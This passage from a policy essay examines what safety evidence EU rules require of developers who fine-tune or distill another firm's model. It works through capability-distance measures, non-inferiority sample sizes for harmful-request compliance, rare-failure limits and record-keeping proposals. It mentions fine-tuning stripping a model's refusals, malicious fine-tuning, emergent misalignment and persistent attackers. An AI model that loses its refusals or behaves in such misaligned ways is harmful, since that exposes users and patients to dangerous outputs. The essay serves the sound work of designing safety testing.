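Below the one-third threshold, B still has some duties in the EU. It has to design its assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It may also have duties under the rules for high-risk systems and laws on medical devices, data protection and liability, which the Commission's guidelines don't change. But B doesn't have to check whether fine-tuning weakened A1's refusals or brought out a dangerous skill, unless one of these laws requires it.

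Some responsibility stays with A. If A1 has systemic risk, the Code requires A to make its safeguards robust enough against attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, given how it releases the model, and to test them. If A publishes the weights, it can't meet this requirement by relying on filters on its own servers. A worst-case study like OpenAI's would be an obvious way to provide part of the evidence.

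If A1 doesn't have systemic risk, B may receive very little information from A. The Act exempts providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk from having to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. To qualify, A must still publish information about A1's capabilities and limitations, but not its safety test results. In that case, B has no duty as a model provider to test its assistant and no right to see how A tested A1.

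Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate the models of companies that count as providers and restrict those models' access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine these companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't cover a derivative whose developer isn't a provider.

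#### Is the gap justified?

There are good reasons not to treat everyone who fine-tunes a model as its provider. People make huge numbers of derivatives, many of them for research or narrow tasks, and a full risk assessment would cost far more than most of these projects. Computation is also fairly easy to estimate before training, so a small company can work out whether it counts as a provider without hiring a safety team. And most derivatives are less capable than the leading models, so even one that refuses nothing may add little to the risk of a large-scale attack.

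The original developer, A, is also better placed to study catastrophic risks because it has the most money and knowledge. If A has done a sound worst-case study, asking thousands of derivative developers to repeat it would bring little benefit. The threshold works reasonably well here because it leaves the expensive test to A.

The weakness of using computation is that it measures how much training B did but is a poor guide to how that training affected the model's safety. A can't test B's finished assistant unless B gives A access, and if B downloaded the weights, A may not know the assistant exists. A derivative can therefore comply with the rules for model providers even though nobody has tested its safety since B changed it.

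The objection is strongest for safeguard and propensity claims, which A's worst-case study can't settle. Running the same few hundred requests through A1 and the finished assistant would take B far less work than a full risk assessment. A rule that makes B do either everything or nothing is hard to defend, especially when the choice depends on a threshold that B's fine-tuning falls below by a factor of 5,000.

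## What should a standard for another developer's derivative require?

A rule that falls between requiring everything of B and requiring nothing would have to specify how close B's assistant must be to A1, in which respects, and how much testing is enough to show that closeness. Researchers have several ways to measure the distance between a model and a modified version of it, but most detect whether the model has changed, and B needs to know whether it has become more dangerous.

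### Measuring how far a model has moved

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, asked when a modified model behaves differently enough for the AI Act to treat it as a new one. They wrote the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it isn't official policy. They explain that a developer can test both models and compare their behaviour directly, or estimate the change from proxies, meaning facts about the modification such as how much computation and data it took.

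For direct comparison, they prefer capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in several broad abilities, which testers work out from how often the model succeeds at tasks of increasing difficulty. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs:

*d* = Σ |*C*ᵢ(original) − *C*ᵢ(modified)|.

Suppose A1 has levels of 3, 4, 2 and 5 in four abilities, and B's assistant has levels of 3.5, 3, 2 and 5. The distance between the two models is 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose a sum because the distances of successive modifications then add up, as long as later changes don't reverse earlier ones. If another developer trained B's assistant further and restored the second ability to 4, the new model would be only 0.5 away from A1, although the distances of the two modifications add up to 2.5.

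Gains and losses also count equally in the sum, so an assistant that gains a level in an ability useful for cyberattacks is as far from A1 as one that loses a level. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, but a safety standard should be much stricter about a gain in such an ability.

Proxies take less work, and B can calculate most of them before it starts training. The EU's one-third threshold for computation is one example. Others are the cost of the modification, the amount and variety of the data, the number of weights changed and, for quantisation, the loss of precision. However, figures may not be comparable across methods, since LoRA may achieve the same result as full fine-tuning with much less computation.

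Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators run experiments on the most common methods. For quantisation, a regulator might store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each profile changes. If the number of bits predicts the change well, the regulator can set a limit for that method. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no limits themselves because they regard them as a policy choice.

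It also notes that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. This counts against using computation as a measure of safety, because training can remove a model's refusals. A light modification is unlikely to give A1 expert skill in biology, but it could easily make A1 refuse fewer requests for information it already has.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have the same profile and still fail on different questions. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed it to find out how far language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA measures only the agreement beyond that:

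CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To calculate observed agreement on multiple-choice questions, testers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average these sums over all questions. If they can see only the chosen answers, they give each chosen option a probability of 1, so the observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models chose the same option.

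The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has *k* options, it is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a negative value means they agree less than that.

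Suppose A1 and B's assistant each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 75 questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. CAPA is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, which means the models share many mistakes but are far from interchangeable.

#### Why similar answers need not mean similar safety

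CAPA doesn't show which of two models is worse. Suppose A1 complies with 4 of 100 harmful requests, and B's assistant complies with the same 4 and 4 others. If testers count refusal as the right answer and compliance as the only wrong one, CAPA is about 0.65. It would be the same if the results were swapped and B's assistant were the safer one.

The choice of questions matters even more, because ordinary benchmarks contain few harmful requests and hardly any situations that would tempt a model to deceive somebody. Tang and Yen collected correct answers from two teachers, but comparing those answers would not have shown how differently the teachers treated harm to people. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and so its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

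High agreement isn't good evidence of inheritance either. Goel and colleagues found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. C's model could therefore agree closely with A2 on a benchmark without inheriting anything that makes A2 safe.

They also found that language models used as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. This experiment was about correctness rather than harm, but it gives B a reason not to choose A1 or a close relative of A1 as the judge.

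### How many prompts does a safety comparison need?

A safety standard should therefore compare harm directly, with a non-inferiority test on harmful requests. B first has to choose the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make automated decisions, uses two percentage points for accuracy but advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would have severe consequences.

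*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows why developers should fix the margin in advance. It tested whether programming models stored at about four bits per weight were at most three points worse than more precise versions, using 542 tasks. After a correction for multiple comparisons, one size of model passed easily and two narrowly missed, with a *p*-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. If the margin weren't already fixed, a developer with a product to sell might respond to such a result by widening it to 3.2 points.

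Suppose A1 complies with 5% of the requests in B's test, and B sets a margin of two points. B wants at most a 5% risk of passing an assistant that is two points worse, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as safe as A1. In a normal distribution, these requirements correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842. If each model receives its own random sample of requests, the number needed for each is

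*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 1,470.

The number depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | Requests for each model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,470 |
| B accepts only a 2.5% risk of passing an unsafe assistant | 1,860 |
| B's assistant really complies with 6% | 6,420 |
| The margin is one point | 5,870 |
| Both models receive the same requests and disagree on 4% of them | 620 |

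The assistant in the third row is one point worse than A1. That is within the margin, but B would need more than four times as many requests to show reliably that it is. B should plan for this case because fine-tuning often makes a model somewhat less safe.

The improvement in the last row would take B the least work. When both models receive the same requests, the difficulty of each request affects both, so much of the noise cancels out. Zhang and colleagues stress that this comparison requires the exact reference model. B has A1's weights, so it can run A1 at any time. C can send requests to A2 only while A keeps the same version in service, and A's filters may block many of them.

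These figures apply to a single measure. If B also wants to show that its assistant is no less honest and gives no worse advice on doses, the assistant has to pass three tests. Zhang and colleagues show that B doesn't need a stricter error limit for each test when the assistant must pass all of them. But if the results are independent and a good assistant has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has a 51% chance of passing all three. To raise that to 80%, B would need about 2,300 requests for each model on each measure, assuming similar failure rates. If the assistant fails and B retrains it, B needs new requests for the next attempt.

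#### Repeated and reworded requests

B can't reach 1,470 by running 100 requests about 15 times each. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents that must follow policies, made this point about its own results. It ran 15 tasks in six variants, but treated the 90 pairs of runs as 15 tasks rather than 90 independent results. It had set a margin of ten points, and four of the six variants failed the non-inferiority test only because the range of uncertainty was wider than that margin. Of two variants with the same model, one was 13 points worse and the other was 13 points better.

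Rewording a request provides a little more information than repeating it. Suppose B takes 147 harmful requests, writes ten versions of each, and finds a correlation of 0.3 between the results for versions of the same request. The 1,470 prompts then provide about as much information as 1,470 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 397, independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for clustered data like these.

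The judge also adds noise. In a worked example, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses 5% as the typical share of verdicts that a Claude or Gemini judge changes when it judges the same material again, which is more than twice B's margin. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but B should still have the judge assess each answer several times, or have people check the answers on which A1 and the assistant differ.

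#### Rare failures and absolute limits

For some failures, comparison with A1 is the wrong test. If A1 recommended a fatal dose in 0.5% of relevant conversations, B could hardly defend its assistant by showing that it did no worse. The two-point margin is also far too loose when failure rates are low. If A1 complied with 0.2% of harmful requests, B's assistant could comply with 2.2%, eleven times the rate, and still pass.

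B needs an absolute limit for such failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 0.1% of cases, B has to run enough independent trials without a single failure to satisfy

(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 3,000 trials. If one failure occurs, B needs about 4,740 in total. The result applies only to the kind of conversation that B tested. It also offers little comfort against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

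### Why the reference has to stay fixed

The slow decline can build up along a chain of developers, just as it can over A's own updates. Suppose A1 complies with 5% of harmful requests, and five developers in turn each build on the previous model, compare the result only with that model and use up the whole two-point margin. The rate rises to 7%, 9%, 11%, 13% and then 15%. If every developer had compared its model with A1, the second would have failed at 9%.

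*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines both ways of comparing for AI medical devices that change automatically under an approved plan. One policy compares each new version with the first approved version, and the other compares it with the current one. Both require the new version to be better on at least one measure and no worse than the margin allows on the rest. Neither limits the number of bad approvals over time, and in simulations, policies without such a limit regularly let performance decline.

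When models are compared with a fixed reference, an unacceptable version can pass if the developer submits enough of them. If a developer submits 20 unacceptable versions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A fixed reference also allows later improvements to be lost. If A reduced the compliance rate from 5% in A1 to 1% in A2, a later version could have a 6% rate and still be within two points of A1. Developers should therefore compare a new model with both the original and its immediate parent.

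Feng and colleagues solve the problem of repeated testing with an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, so the expected number of bad approvals stays under control however many versions the maker proposes. This works for A, which can count its own attempts. In a chain of five developers, no developer counts the other four's failed attempts, so each would have to publish its own.

### Proposals for testing and records

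A comparison with A1 is possible only if somebody has kept A1 and recorded what later developers did to it.

#### Testing the original and the derivative together

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes "federated compliance." A tests its original model in a general setting and publishes the results. B runs the same tests on A1 and on its assistant, examines any differences, and also tests the assistant in the setting where doctors will use it. The method works for any number of derivatives because they all share the same original and tests.

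One reason to compare a modified model with the original is to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a car insurance chatbot built on another developer's model discriminates against some customers. The original developer is responsible if the original model does the same, and whoever modified it is responsible if only the modified version discriminates.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it needs a better statistical test. Hacker and Holweg would blame the modification unless the original produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate. That repeats the mistake of the "no detected harm" rule, because a small test of A1 would make A look innocent even if the fault was in A1. A court or regulator would need a test of A1 large enough to detect such a fault.

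They suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified versions of their models, so that the originals stay available. A new law could encourage A to take part by having courts presume that A was at fault, until it showed otherwise, if it hadn't deposited its model. A could still keep its weights secret by giving evidence to a neutral party under a confidentiality agreement. The repository adds little for an open-weight model like A1, since many people already have copies, but it would help C, which can't otherwise be sure of finding the same A2 a year later. A neutral party could also run the comparison for C without showing C the weights.

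#### Safety cards that end with the release

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card, a standard form that developers would publish alongside an open-weight model. Each card applies to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model has to update or replace the card, and distillation, merging or new safety training calls for a new evaluation. B could refer to A1's card but not copy it, and would have to mark which parts still apply.

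The form requires the exact base model and version, any merging, and any further pre-training. It also requires a list of other models whose outputs influenced the derivative, and whether they affected its abilities, style or refusals. C would have to name A2 even though it used none of A's weights. Another part covers the derivative's behaviour under several kinds of attack, with the test size, the judge and the date.

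The expiry rule is the most useful part because it makes fresh evidence the default. At present, B could copy A1's description to its own page, and readers might assume the claims still held. But the template makes numerical benchmarks optional and gives priority to the model's origins. That is the wrong priority for assessing B's refusals, since even a perfect account of the training data wouldn't show how often the assistant complies with harmful requests.

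Developers also fill in the cards themselves and may leave out bad results. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Demand from users seems unlikely to be enough, since downloads had almost no relation to how thoroughly developers documented safety among the 500 popular models the study examined.

#### Lighter duties for small developers

Hacker and Holweg accept that full compliance may be too expensive for small companies. They would let small companies that customise existing models follow codes of conduct, fill in templates and carry out consequence scanning, in which a developer works through how a change might affect everyone concerned. These companies would still be liable for harm in the same way as large ones, which Hacker and Holweg think is right.

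Liability gives a small company a reason to be careful, but the company may not have the money to compensate many injured patients. The risk to a patient also doesn't depend on how many people B employs. Giving small developers free test sets and a shared testing service would make more sense than letting them test less.

### How much should B have to repeat?

#### The case for testing every derivative afresh

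The simplest rule would treat every modification as potentially dangerous until tests show otherwise. Evidence from fine-tuning supports this rule, since published derivatives varied so much that neither their purpose nor their closeness to the original predicted their safety. A universal rule would also prevent developers from avoiding tests by describing a large change as a small one.

The main objection is the burden on developers. Hacker and Holweg fear that many lack the skills and staff to test every change rigorously. Full evaluations would also be wasted on derivatives that nobody else uses.

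The second problem can easily be solved by requiring tests when a developer releases a model or puts it to use, rather than after every training run. The first depends on what the testing involves. Running 1,470 requests through both A1 and the assistant, with answers of 500 tokens, produces about 1.5 million tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights, that takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the computation that B used for fine-tuning. Checking answers by hand costs more. Spending two minutes on each of 300 disputed answers would take ten hours, which a company that sells software to doctors can afford.

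B probably couldn't do expert studies of biological weapons or long simulated cyberattacks well, and requiring thousands of small developers to try would also spread hazardous test material.

#### The case for relying on the original's evidence

One good study by A can serve every developer who uses A1, especially if it includes worst-case tests. Letting developers rely on A's study also rewards A for publishing good evidence, since they would have a reason to prefer its models to those of a competitor that publishes less.

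But this argument covers only what A tested, and it is weak for anything B's training may have changed. The "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU's code partly accounts for this because it applies to each risk separately.

Relying on A's results can also leave neither developer responsible for the safety of B's assistant. A can reasonably say that it never saw the assistant, and B can reasonably say that it trusted A. A standard could prevent this by requiring B to state which of A's results it relies on and why its own changes don't affect them. If B couldn't explain why, it would have to run the test itself.

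#### A middle course

Hacker and Holweg prefer a combined test, under which a developer would take on the duties of a model provider if it crossed the EU's computing threshold or if consequence scanning revealed a major risk. They would like the law to eventually include two intermediate sets of duties. A developer that made a substantial modification would have to assess the risks before release, in proportion to the change. A developer that made a minor modification would have to write down its analysis of the consequences but wouldn't have to test the model.

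Under their scheme, fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually count as minor, and fine-tuning on hate speech would count as substantial however little computation it took. They class reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial, so B's reward for sounding confident to doctors would put it in the stricter group. They always treat a distilled model as new, which would give C the full duties.

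This is better than a compute threshold alone, but the lighter set of duties depends too much on foresight, because a developer can't write down a risk it hasn't thought of. Hacker and Holweg themselves point out that even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, which few people would have foreseen before Betley's team published its results.

The middle course therefore needs a minimum test for every derivative that other people will use. This test should compare the derivative with its original model on harmful requests and on ordinary questions from many subjects. Derivatives with larger changes would also need tests of dangerous skills and of behavior in the intended setting.

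Critics of Chae and colleagues object that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often cost a lot, crowd out more useful information and help hardly anyone, and this objection would apply here too. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of safety cards are technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers, and that weak voluntary standards may lead to harsher laws. Their reply is convincing for a company like B but less so for a hobbyist facing a nine-part form. For a hobbyist's model, a page giving the exact original model, the training data and two rates of harmful compliance would provide most of the value.

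### What each kind of developer would have to show

The table below combines the evidence and proposals discussed so far. No regulator has adopted it. A fine-tune is "light" if it uses a modest amount of ordinary data, raises no new hazard, and adds no new rewards, tools or types of input. Any other fine-tune is "heavy", however little computation it took, so B's medical assistant is heavy. "Cooperation" means that the teacher's developer shares its test records and keeps a fixed version of the teacher available for comparison.

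| | Access to the reference | Lineage records | Claims that may be inherited | Tests to repeat | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own update | Complete, including weights, past results and rejected versions | The developer's own files | Those that the change gives no reason to doubt | Non-inferiority against both the first and the current version; dangerous skills if the model has become more capable | Continue existing monitoring; withdraw the update if new faults appear |
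| Light fine-tune | The original's exact weights | Original version, data, method and settings | Capability claims that the original developer tested on versions trained for misuse | Refusals, honesty and ordinary advice, with the original tested alongside | Record failures; follow warnings about the original |
| Heavy fine-tune | The original's exact weights and, if possible, its training and test records | As for a light fine-tune, plus rewards, tools and any hazardous subjects in the data | Capability claims based on such tests, only in areas that the change doesn't affect | As for a light fine-tune, plus dangerous skills in affected areas, conduct in the intended setting and absolute limits on grave failures | Release gradually; have experts review samples of real use |
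| Distillation with the teacher's cooperation | A fixed version of the teacher and its test records, or a neutral party that can run it | Student's base model, teacher's version, questions asked and answers removed | None automatically; the teacher's known faults show what to test | Capabilities, propensities and safeguards, for both the base model and the finished student; resistance to further fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Both developers report incidents to each other |
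| Distillation without the teacher's cooperation | Sampled answers only, perhaps from more than one model | Student's base model and source of the answers, with unknowns marked as unknown | None | The same tests, judged mainly against absolute limits because the reference is uncertain | The student's developer monitors alone and retests when a fault in the teacher becomes public |
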